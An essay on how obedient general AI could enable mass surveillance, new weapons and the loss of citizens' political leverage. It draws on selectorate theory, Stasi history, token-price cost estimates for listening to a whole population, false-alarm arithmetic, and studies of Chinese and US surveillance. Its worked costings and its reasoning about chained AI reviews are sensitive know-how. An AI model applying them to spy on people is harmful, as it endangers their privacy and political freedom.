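# Surveillance, weapons and the displacement of populations as risks of artificial general intelligence

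## The three claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, and so could do most paid mental work. Some writers worry that AGI would endanger ordinary people even if it did exactly what its owners asked. This differs from the most familiar worry, which is that AGI might escape its makers' control. These writers make three claims.

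- AGI would let a few people watch, and so control, everyone else.
- It would give its owners new weapons, and armed forces that need no soldiers.
- It would remove the economic reason that governments have to look after their citizens.

The last claim concerns displacement, which here means losing one's place in the economy and in politics, not forced migration. Economists use the word more narrowly, for the loss of a job to a machine. The argument about AGI is that people would first lose their jobs and then lose whatever political influence they had because others needed their work.

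### What counts as AGI, and how near it is

Definitions of AGI differ, and the three claims depend on different parts of them. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay against building AGI at all, takes the letters to stand for autonomy (acting without constant supervision), generality (range) and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). He defines AGI as combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale in 2023, on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works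 alone for hours, days or weeks at a time. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

For surveillance of a population, the ability to run millions of copies of a system matters more than its exceptional intelligence, because most of the work is listening and reading. Intelligence matters more for inventing a weapon. Displacement depends mainly on autonomy and cost, since a system that needs a person working alongside it keeps that person employed.

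Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely, partly because the definitions do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2025 that "we built AGIs" already and that they had affected society less than people had expected. Amodei wrote a month later that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though possibly much further, and saw a very strong chance of it within the next few years. He extrapolates from a decade of steady gains, which he admits may not continue, and he has a commercial interest in the technology. Surveys of AI researchers point to a later date, around 2040 according to an analysis by the research firm AIMultiple. Four polls from 2012 and 2013 asked experts for the year by which they were 50% confident that AGI would arrive, and the median answers fell between 2040 and 2050. When asked for 90% confidence instead, 16.5% of the experts answered "never". Displacement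 may not follow as soon as AGI arrives, since Amodei himself expects some firms to take years to adopt what already works.

### Misuse and loss of control

Amodei separates the dangers by imagining that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027. A national security adviser would first ask what the country wanted and whether it was hostile. Amodei calls the dangers here autonomy risks; the more common name is loss of control. The adviser would then ask who would give the newcomers instructions if they were obedient. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, and a dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power. Even if the country only traded peacefully, it might put most other people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands.

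The three claims belong to the part of this list where the AI obeys. Solving "alignment", the technical problem of making AI reliably do what people want, would therefore not remove these three risks, and Aguirre makes the same point about many of the risks he lists. Alignment could even make two of the three worse, because a dictator has little use for a drone army that might ignore orders.

"Misuse" is a poor word for displacement, because displacement can happen without anyone misusing AGI. In his chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre points out that developers can train a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but that such safeguards do nothing about lost jobs or concentrated power. These harms come from permitted uses that earn the developer money.

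The distinction between misuse and loss of control may also become less clear over time. Aguirre expects competition to push executives and commanders into handing over decisions they no longer understand, until they only click to approve them. A ruler who governed through such a system might end up with no more control than the people under him. Writers on "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human influence without any coup or revolt, discuss this possibility. The three claims depend only on the earlier stage, in which some people still give the orders.

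### Why rulers need people

The three claims share the premise that a ruler needs the help of many people to rule many people. Someone has to work, pay taxes, inform on neighbours, keep records and fight. The people who do these things can do them badly or stop, which gives them bargaining power. Amodei applies this premise to force, writing that today's autocracies depend on human beings to carry out orders, and that human beings often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He also applies it to the economy, arguing that democracy ultimately rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population.

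Medieval lords needed their serfs but did not give them the vote, so being needed is not enough to give people political power. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the leverage of ordinary citizens is historically unusual and dates from industrialisation. Factories brought large numbers of workers together in cities, in organisations that mattered to the economy, which made unions, protests and strikes more powerful. States also came to rely on broad taxation and on the willingness of ordinary people to make sacrifices in war. On this account, people gain power when rulers depend on them and they can act together to withhold their cooperation. Automation would weaken that dependence, surveillance would make it harder to organise, and machine forces would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

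This premise is close to selectorate theory, a formal theory in political science that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may be a few hundred officers in a junta or about half the voters in a democracy.

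The leader can spend revenue R on private rewards for the coalition, such as cash and contracts, or on public goods that everyone enjoys. Private rewards give each of the coalition's W members R/W. If the same money would buy a public good worth v to each person, the coalition prefers the public good when v is greater than R/W, or equivalently when W is greater than R/v. For example, a ruler with 100 million to spend could give the coalition cash or build a health service worth 500 to each citizen. If the coalition is 1,000 generals and officials, each would get 100,000 in cash, so the ruler pays them. If it is five million voters, each would get only 20, so the ruler does better to build the health service. In this simplified example, the switch comes at a coalition of 200,000.

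The ratio W/S also affects supporters' loyalty. A supporter who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the next coalition, and in the simplest case the chance of getting one is W/S. If the coalition has 1,000 members drawn from a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so supporters stay loyal even to a bad ruler. If W is half of S, they risk far less by leaving.

In these terms, the fear is that AGI would shrink W. A ruler whose machines watch, administer and fight needs to keep fewer people content and has less reason to spend on everybody else. The theory does not establish that this would happen, because in a democracy election law sets the size of the coalition, and a government that automated its army would still need as many votes as before. The argument therefore also needs the claim that election law holds only while enough people can punish a government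 for breaking it. Amodei makes that claim when he warns that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that normally keep an army from turning on its own people. An AI-enabled coup would be the extreme case.

### Mass armies and the vote

The best-known historical support for the premise comes from war. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that states with mass armies needed large numbers of people to accept extraordinary risks, and that mobilisation led to demands for representation and a fair division of the burdens. Britain is the usual example, and what happened there looks very much like a bargain of service for votes. Before the First World War, around two in five adult men could not vote. Parliament introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men over 21, to men of 19 and 20 who had served in the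 war, and to women over 30 who met a property qualification. The 1918 Act also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

The timing does not prove the cause. Parliament had already widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without raising a mass army. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. The Soviet Union fielded one of the largest armies in history and held no free elections. Even the British case fits imperfectly, since many of the women who made the shells were under 30 and did not get the vote in 1918. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted.

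The historical record supports the view that being needed has helped people to win concessions, but it does not show that people who stop being needed will lose them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Institutions can outlive the conditions that helped to produce them. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that both states still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, whereas AGI could remove every form of dependence within a short time. But that also means there is no historical precedent for what would happen if all dependence ended.

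### Where the claims come from

The idea that an elite could control a population it no longer needs is older than the present AI industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and that either the machines make their own decisions or a tiny elite keeps control of them. In the second case, he argues, the elite has better techniques for controlling the masses and no longer needs their work. It might exterminate them, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or keep them comfortable and occupied, with no more freedom than domestic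 animals.

The passage describes displacement in full but mentions surveillance only in outline, as "improved techniques". Joy added the weapons himself, and he feared them in different hands. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Since then, the weapons claim has covered both rulers who no longer need soldiers and small groups that don't need a state, and in both cases fewer people have to agree before something terrible can happen.

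Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that in a completely free market, robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life. But Moravec thought governments could tax those industries and support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. His remark does not explain why a government would keep doing this. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine later based their idea of the "intelligence curse" on that question.

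In a 2015 question-and-answer session, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that everyone could live in leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produce, but that most would end up miserably poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far pointed to the second outcome. A year later, in *LCFI Launch*, his speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, Hawking (2016) named autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption. He separately listed an AI with a will of its own. The speech mentions all three topics in two sentences, without an argument connecting them.

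Aguirre also lists these risks among twelve ways in which AGI could disrupt civilisation, which range from runaway financial markets to the end of human-made culture. His test signals a serious problem when AGI would allow a harm on a scale that is otherwise impossible, somebody stands to gain from it, and existing institutions do not prevent it. The test is a useful filter, though it gives no probability, and for these claims nearly all the dispute is about whether existing institutions prevent the harm.

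Amodei's essay makes all three claims but does not present them as one argument. It discusses autonomous weapons and surveillance together as tools for seizing power, along with propaganda and strategic advice from AI. Citizens' loss of leverage comes in a later part, on the economy, where Amodei says that he agrees with the concern and that others have written about it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

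The forum essay's writer thinks that the usual AI threats to democracy, such as deepfakes and swarms of bots, involve manipulation inside a political system whose balance of power stays roughly the same. The writer sees a deeper danger in a change to that balance through three channels: surveillance, an economy less dependent on human labour, and control of an army of autonomous weapons. The writer calls the military channel the most speculative, and does not claim that workers have already become economically irrelevant. Surveillance is less speculative because states already practise it. In the writer's view, the number of informants, police officers and analysts needed to process what it collects has limited it so far.

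## What general AI would change about mass surveillance

Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about a whole population, not only named suspects. It takes four steps. The state has to collect data, such as camera footage, phone records or conversations, and link each item to a person. It then has to work out what the item means, such as whether two people on a recording are planning a strike or only complaining about their boss. Finally, it has to act on what it learns, with a fine, a cancelled visa or an arrest. Computers made some of these steps cheap decades ago, so the effect of AGI depends on which step still limits governments.

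### From surveillance to spying

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one who spies on them bugs their house and reports their conversations.

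The internet made surveillance very cheap. Phones track locations, credit cards track purchases and apps track contacts, and companies keep the data because storage costs so little. Anyone with access can therefore search past records without having chosen a suspect in advance. Schneier gives the example of searching for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, turned off, and turned back on an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting.

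Spying stayed expensive because people had to listen to the calls. In 2014 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency was recording every telephone call in one foreign country and keeping the recordings for 30 days, while its analysts listened to less than 1% of them. Software could search for keywords, but Schneier calls the keyword searches used by Chinese censors coarse and easy to bypass. Chinese internet users have long replaced banned words with harmless ones that sound similar.

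Language models can do much of the work of a human listener. They can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page or sort millions of conversations by topic. With enough transcripts, a government could ask for the name of everyone who plans to attend a protest. It could also map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing everyone who receives those instructions from them. Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too and that a human listener cannot be copied a million times.

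### What it costs to listen to everyone

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual benchmark for manual surveillance. The BStU, the agency that took over its files, reports that it had 91,015 full-time staff and an estimated 189,000 informers in 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) mentions an earlier estimate of 174,000 informers. East Germany had 16.4 million people, so the Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, compared with one for every 595 in the Soviet KGB (Jedlitschka 2012, *The Lives of Others*). Including the 189,000 informers brings the Stasi's ratio to about one in 59. Many of the staff did work other than spying, since the Stasi also supplied bodyguards, inspected passports and traded in weapons.

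Even this organisation could listen to few people at a time. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi officer, said in a newspaper interview quoted by Reason that a lack of equipment limited his department to tapping 40 telephones at once, so it had to drop an old target to add a new one. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files, the wiretapping department in the early 1980s was short of both staff and equipment for its orders inside East Germany.

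A technical advance in the mid-1980s helped a different department continuously monitor between 30,000 and 40,000 West German telephones, according to an account the CIA published. At its peak, the department produced about 100,000 reports a year, roughly three per telephone. Somebody had to listen to the calls to find out whether they were of interest, and most probably were not.

To estimate what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, suppose that a person speaks 16,000 words a day, or 5.8 million a year. The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues measured about that daily number among university students in 2007. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so one person's speech for a year comes to about 7.8 million tokens. In October 2026, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna, one of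 OpenAI's cheapest models, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, reading everything one person said in a year would cost about $0.80. Google charges $2 per million for its larger Pro model, which raises the cost to about $16.

The table extends the sum to a country with 80 million adults.

| Method | List price | One adult for a year | 80 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts with GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.80 | $62 million |
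| Reading transcripts with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 per million tokens | $2.30 | $190 million |
| Reading transcripts with Gemini Pro | $2 per million tokens | $16 | $1.25 billion |
| Giving recordings directly to Flash-Lite | $0.30 per million tokens | $20 | $1.6 billion |
| Transcribing recordings with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | about $0.005 per minute | $220 | $18 billion |

Transcription is by far the largest cost, because someone who says 16,000 words a day talks for about two hours, at the 175 tokens a minute that Google assumes for speech. A government could avoid most of this expense by giving the recordings directly to a cheap model that accepts sound, or by running free speech-recognition software on its own computers, such as the software OpenAI has given away since 2022. The fourth row shows the first option and assumes 25 tokens per second of sound, the rate Google uses for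 transcription. Emails and text messages need no transcription.

Storage and output add little to the cost. A year of transcripts for 80 million people would fit on a few hundred hard drives. A one-page daily summary would cost about $0.10 per person per year at Luna's output price of $0.50 per million tokens.

AI prices sometimes rise. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for its V4 Flash model in May 2026, and by September its *Models & Pricing* listed $0.22 at off-peak times and $0.44 at peak times. But DeepSeek publishes the model for anyone to run, and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at $0.05 for customers who can wait a day for the result. A state with its own computers would not need any AI company's permission to use such a model.

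At the Stasi's ratio of staff to citizens, a population of 80 million would need about 440,000 secret police, who would cost about $13 billion a year at $30,000 each. That is about ten times the cost of reading everyone's speech with Gemini Pro and more than 200 times the cost with Luna, although Google's transcription service at its list price would cost more than the secret police. The comparison understates the cost of doing the same work with people, because the Stasi never heard most of what East Germans said. A state would need about 20 million people working eight-hour shifts to hear two hours of talk a day from each of 80 million adults.

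These calculations assume that the state already has the recordings. No state records everything its people say face to face, though the equipment to do so is widespread. Schneier points out that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening, though their makers do not yet save the conversations. For now, the realistic targets for mass spying are phone calls and written messages, and there is much less of them to process.

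### False alarms

Errors are a more serious obstacle than price, because almost everyone a mass system examines is innocent. Suppose that 8,000 of the 80 million adults are organising opposition to the government. An AI system reads everyone's conversations, flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It finds 7,920 organisers but also flags about 800,000 other people, so only about 1% of the people on its list are organisers.

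If a share p of the population are organisers, and the system flags a share d of them and a share f of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are organisers is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Here p is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.98%. Organisers are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 100 to 1, even though the system classifies 99% of people correctly.

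A second AI review with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would keep about 7,840 of the organisers and only 1% of the 800,000 innocent people, or about 8,000. Organisers would then make up about half of the remaining list, and a third such review would raise their share to about 99%.

But the reviews may well make the same mistakes. If both use the same model, they share its training and its weaknesses. Even two different models would work from the same transcript, which may contain a wrong word or attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. Both could also take a sarcastic joke about storming the palace seriously. In 2025 Elliot Kim and his colleagues compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

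Even a small overlap of this kind removes most of the benefit. If the second review repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 80,000 innocent people stay on the list and organisers make up only 9% of it. If it repeats half, organisers make up about 2%. A check that draws on different evidence, such as bank payments or a visit from an investigator, is more likely to be independent than another reading of the same words.

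A government that wants to punish only the guilty therefore still needs investigators, though fewer than the Stasi had. At an hour per person, about 450 officers could review all 808,000 flagged people in a year.

Many governments do not hold themselves to that standard, so the number of false alarms is much less of an obstacle for them. The first review alone finds all but 80 of the 8,000 organisers. A ruler who wants to break up the opposition may be willing to harass 800,000 innocent people, or 1% of adults, to achieve this, particularly if the penalty is a travel ban rather than prison. False alarms still harm such a ruler, because they create grievances and make obeying a less reliable way to stay safe.

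*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, in western China. The platform gathers biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, mainly on Uyghurs, but simple fixed rules determine who is detained. The researchers found that officials also treated signs as arbitrary as emotions and changes in facial expression as evidence of criminality. They argue that extensive surveillance combined with crude decision rules enabled mass detention.

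The researchers describe a similar tolerance of error in Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Investigative reports put its error margin at 10% and found that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. The Israeli military says analysts verified whether each target met its legal criteria.

Amsterdam's city government took errors more seriously. When developers tested SlimmeCheck, the city's system for detecting welfare fraud, they found it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues could confirm had been shut down.

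### What governments use now

According to Schneier's July 2026 article *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. Schneier describes the case of Lao Duan, whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When Duan visited Beijing, a camera system recognised him at a major intersection, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and citizen number with a message that he was untrustworthy. The system identified and punished him without having to interpret anything he had said.

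China is now adding systems that process language. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines this expansion. The institute's summary, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, in The Strategist, says that language models and generative AI are already being used for repression. Press coverage in the OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) mentions AI that monitors and censors online content, tracks users and recommends sentences to courts.

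Other findings are harder to assess. The Geopost's *China towards digital dictatorship* (2025), a news summary of the same report, also describes systems that predict protests and observe the emotional state of prisoners. A police force can buy a system for predicting protests even if its predictions are inaccurate. The Geopost also cites analysts who believe that AI lets China carry out mass surveillance with fewer people. This claim bears most directly on AGI, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the staffing of China's security services is secret.

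Russia has used face recognition against protesters. Moscow's government introduced the face recognition system Sfera on the metro as part of a modern payment system, and Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 it had led to 141 residents being detained for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before they had done anything.

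In the United States, most of the recent evidence concerns the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration police, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The University of Michigan STPP's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that combines personal information from separate government databases, tracks people's movements with licence-plate readers and breaks into phones without their owners' knowledge. The OECD (2025), which keeps a register of AI incidents, treats ICE's face recognition and social media monitoring as current uses rather than future hazards. The American Immigration Council's *Mission Creep* reports that the government now also identifies and investigates US citizens with tools it once justified for tracking noncitizens.

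These tools make mistakes in the linking step too. ICE agents carry Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a face with a database of millions of photographs. According to Quartz, the agency told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer on immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. During a raid in Oregon, the app gave two wrong names for the same detained woman.

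Growth in the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI is harder to measure than the use itself. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts more than 200 AI uses in the department's January 2026 inventory, almost 40% more than in July 2025. ICE added 24, including tools that process tips from the public and review social media posts and phone data. However, the inventory includes projects still in development. Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement* also puts the number at nearly 200 near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, so part of the increase since July only restored an earlier total.

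Spending is a clearer sign of expansion. Guerrero (2026) reports that three campaign groups examined federal contracts and found that the value of immigration-enforcement contracts with 11 large surveillance companies doubled in 2025, and was higher in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Some of the most ambitious American plans may not yet be working systems. In April 2025, ICE awarded the data company Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* describes as a platform for streamlining and expanding deportation. ICE also planned to spend up to $50 million on monitoring social media around the clock, according to Quartz. TagTeam's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* acknowledges that claims about AI surveillance in airports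 and the analysis of all emergency calls rest on documents that hackers allegedly took from DHS. These claims deserve less weight than the department's own inventory.

Local surveillance in democracies can also grow without a central plan. The company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in over 6,000 American cities, and its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Police must record a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found these reasons are often too vague to audit. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition.

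Evidence on countries that import the technology is much thinner. Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a summary of the Australian report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. The best-known international count dates from 2019, when Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries and reported that Chinese companies had supplied at least 63 countries. These figures show that the equipment has spread widely, but not whether a government that buys face recognition cameras uses them against car thieves, against the opposition or hardly at all.

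### Whether AGI would add much

Nearly all the AI that governments are known to use for surveillance today is narrow, meaning software for one kind of task such as matching faces or reading number plates. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can enable authoritarian practices without highly capable models or AGI. They want policymakers to treat this as a present danger, and worry that attention to frontier models distracts from it. On this view AGI would add little, because governments can already identify, track and punish people in large numbers.

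The objection is right about collecting and linking data. A face-recognition system that already matches faces correctly would gain nothing from being able to write a legal brief. The objection is also partly right about understanding the data. The cheap language models in the cost table can already summarise conversations, and few people would call GPT-6 Luna an AGI, so a government could start mass surveillance with the models now on sale.

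The objection is weaker on how much human work narrow systems still require. Xinjiang is its best example, yet the authorities there needed many people to run their system. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policing, counted about 100,000 security jobs that the region advertised in the year to mid-2017. Xinjiang had about 24 million residents, so these jobs alone equaled about one for every 240 people, close to the Stasi's one in 180. Officials also collected some of the data themselves, entering residents' religious practices into the platform.

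AGI could take over much of this remaining work, starting with investigation. Today's models can flag a suspicious conversation, but a system that could work alone for days could also compare it with the suspect's movements and payments, test innocent explanations and write up the case. If each investigation cost $100, checking all 808,000 flagged people in the earlier example would cost about $81 million. These investigations would add the different kinds of evidence that make a second review worthwhile, provided that AGI was good at weighing them. A government that cares about accuracy would gain the most. This is an uncomfortable result, because false alarms are one of the practical reasons for such a government to avoid mass surveillance.

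AGI could also replace informers, at least online. The Stasi relied on 189,000 informers because, unlike a wiretap, a person could join a reading group or ask a friend what he really thought. A system that could keep up a convincing friendship for months could do the same with thousands of people at once. There is no public evidence of a government doing this on a large scale, and it would work only if people continued to trust others they had never met in person.

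Acting on the results of surveillance would remain the hardest step to automate, because an arrest still requires a person or a machine to be physically present. Software can already issue fines, block payments and cancel travel permits. Schneier expects future systems to enforce any rule the authorities choose the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, but with immediate fines.

AGI could also make mass surveillance easier to keep secret. Edward Snowden could expose the National Security Agency's programmes in 2013 because he worked inside them as a contractor, and a service that employs hundreds of thousands of people has many potential leakers. If AGI did the reading, investigating and record-keeping, a few hundred trusted officials might be enough to monitor a whole country.

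## Whether watching people is enough to control them

A government that can monitor a whole country does not necessarily control it. The Stasi watched East Germans more closely than almost any other secret police has watched a population, yet the government it protected fell in 1989. Control here means changing what people do, such as getting them to stay at home instead of joining a march. Surveillance can change behaviour by frightening people who know they may be watched, or by helping the police arrest organisers before a protest begins. A ruler can also use AI to persuade people, which does not require surveillance but may work better if the ruler already knows their beliefs and worries.

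### Fear of being seen

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching them. Some supporters of surveillance count this as a benefit. Schneier quotes Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting."

The best-known measurements of how surveillance affects behaviour concern June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the National Security Agency. Millions of people learned about surveillance that was already under way, so researchers could look for changes in behaviour caused by the knowledge alone. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jon Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using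 a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Together, they averaged 2.78 million views a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards.

Readership might have been falling anyway, so Penney also fitted the equation

views = b₀ + b₁ × (month) + b₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since June 2013).

Here b₁ is the existing trend, b₂ the sudden change in June 2013 and b₃ any later change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had caused huge jumps in its readership. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by about 694,000, or just under 25%. They had been growing by 41,000 a month and then began shrinking by 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that June, so the disclosures could account for a drop of about 10 percentage points. Alex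 Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles about domestic security agencies. The worrying articles lost 26% of their views and the agency articles lost 19%, although the 19% loss could be due to chance. After he corrected for the tendency of one month's readership to resemble the last, the losses were 25% and 7%. The gap was therefore 7 points before the correction and 18 points after it.

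We cannot tell from page views why people stopped reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The long-term decline also appears only when the Hamas article is left out. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. The evidence supports a real but modest effect among people who had little reason to expect punishment for reading an encyclopedia.

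People should fear surveillance more where punishment is likely. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises work by the political scientist Xu Xu, who combined an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin. He concluded that digital surveillance and surveillance by human agents both deter Chinese citizens from taking part in politics. He expects digital surveillance to spread with less resistance because people find it less intrusive. People who fear surveillance may also be careful about what they tell researchers, which is a weakness of any survey on this subject.

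Surveillance may lose its effect over time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that they gradually get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. If so, people eventually stop fearing cameras that never lead to a penalty. Automatic fines of the kind Schneier predicts would keep reminding them that the risk is real.

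Schneier worries most about what such enforcement would do to social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were illegal and widely considered immoral, and attitudes changed partly because some people broke the law and others saw that little harm followed. A system that caught every offence would have stopped that lawbreaking early. He offers no data for this, and open campaigning has also changed laws. But many campaigns began among people who had good reason to meet in private.

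### Arresting organisers before they act

A protest can depend on very few people. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the police could identify and detain the person waiting for one rioter, that single arrest would leave the instigator rioting alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two.

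In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) predicts how surveillance changes a dictatorship. He divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who cannot tell the two apart relies on co-optation, which means keeping people loyal with benefits instead of punishment. Public services can win over the moderates and leave the radicals isolated. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, locking them up is cheaper, so Xu expects more arrests and less spending on everyone else.

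Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China completed earlier in some places than in others. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. He compared how spending changed in the counties of each group. Depending on the statistical method, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in the counties with finished systems.

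The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each gained about 0.1 political prisoners a year compared with other counties. This nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but amounts to only one extra prisoner per county per decade, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties. Such small numbers fit the theory that a few well-chosen arrests are enough to control people. They also make the result sensitive to gaps in the human rights groups' lists that supply the data.

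The spending results mostly fit as well. In counties that finished the first phase early, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less than elsewhere and agricultural spending by about 10 million less, while education spending showed no clear difference. After the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and lower harvests than expected, but about the expected number of welfare centres and school pupils. Harvests are a doubtful measure of government generosity, since they could also have fallen because the pilot counties were losing farmland to growing cities.

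Xu did not measure protests, so his study cannot show that the arrests prevented any. By 2017 the difference in prisoners between pilot and other counties had disappeared. He suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. The first explanation would suggest that the system worked well and the second that it did not, but his data cannot distinguish between them.

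*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with contracts between local police and face-recognition companies. Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest, so a simple comparison of places with more and less of the technology would make it look as if it caused protests.

The researchers got around this by using the weather. Some conditions make protests more likely, and officials cannot control them. The question was whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more face recognition. Leaving out the other terms in their equation, they estimated

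unrest = 0.92 × (favourable weather) − 0.23 × (favourable weather × police AI),

with each quantity measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much places and periods typically differ. One standard deviation more police AI therefore reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without face recognition had no clear effect. Neither did face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the explanation that richer or more modern places simply have fewer protests.

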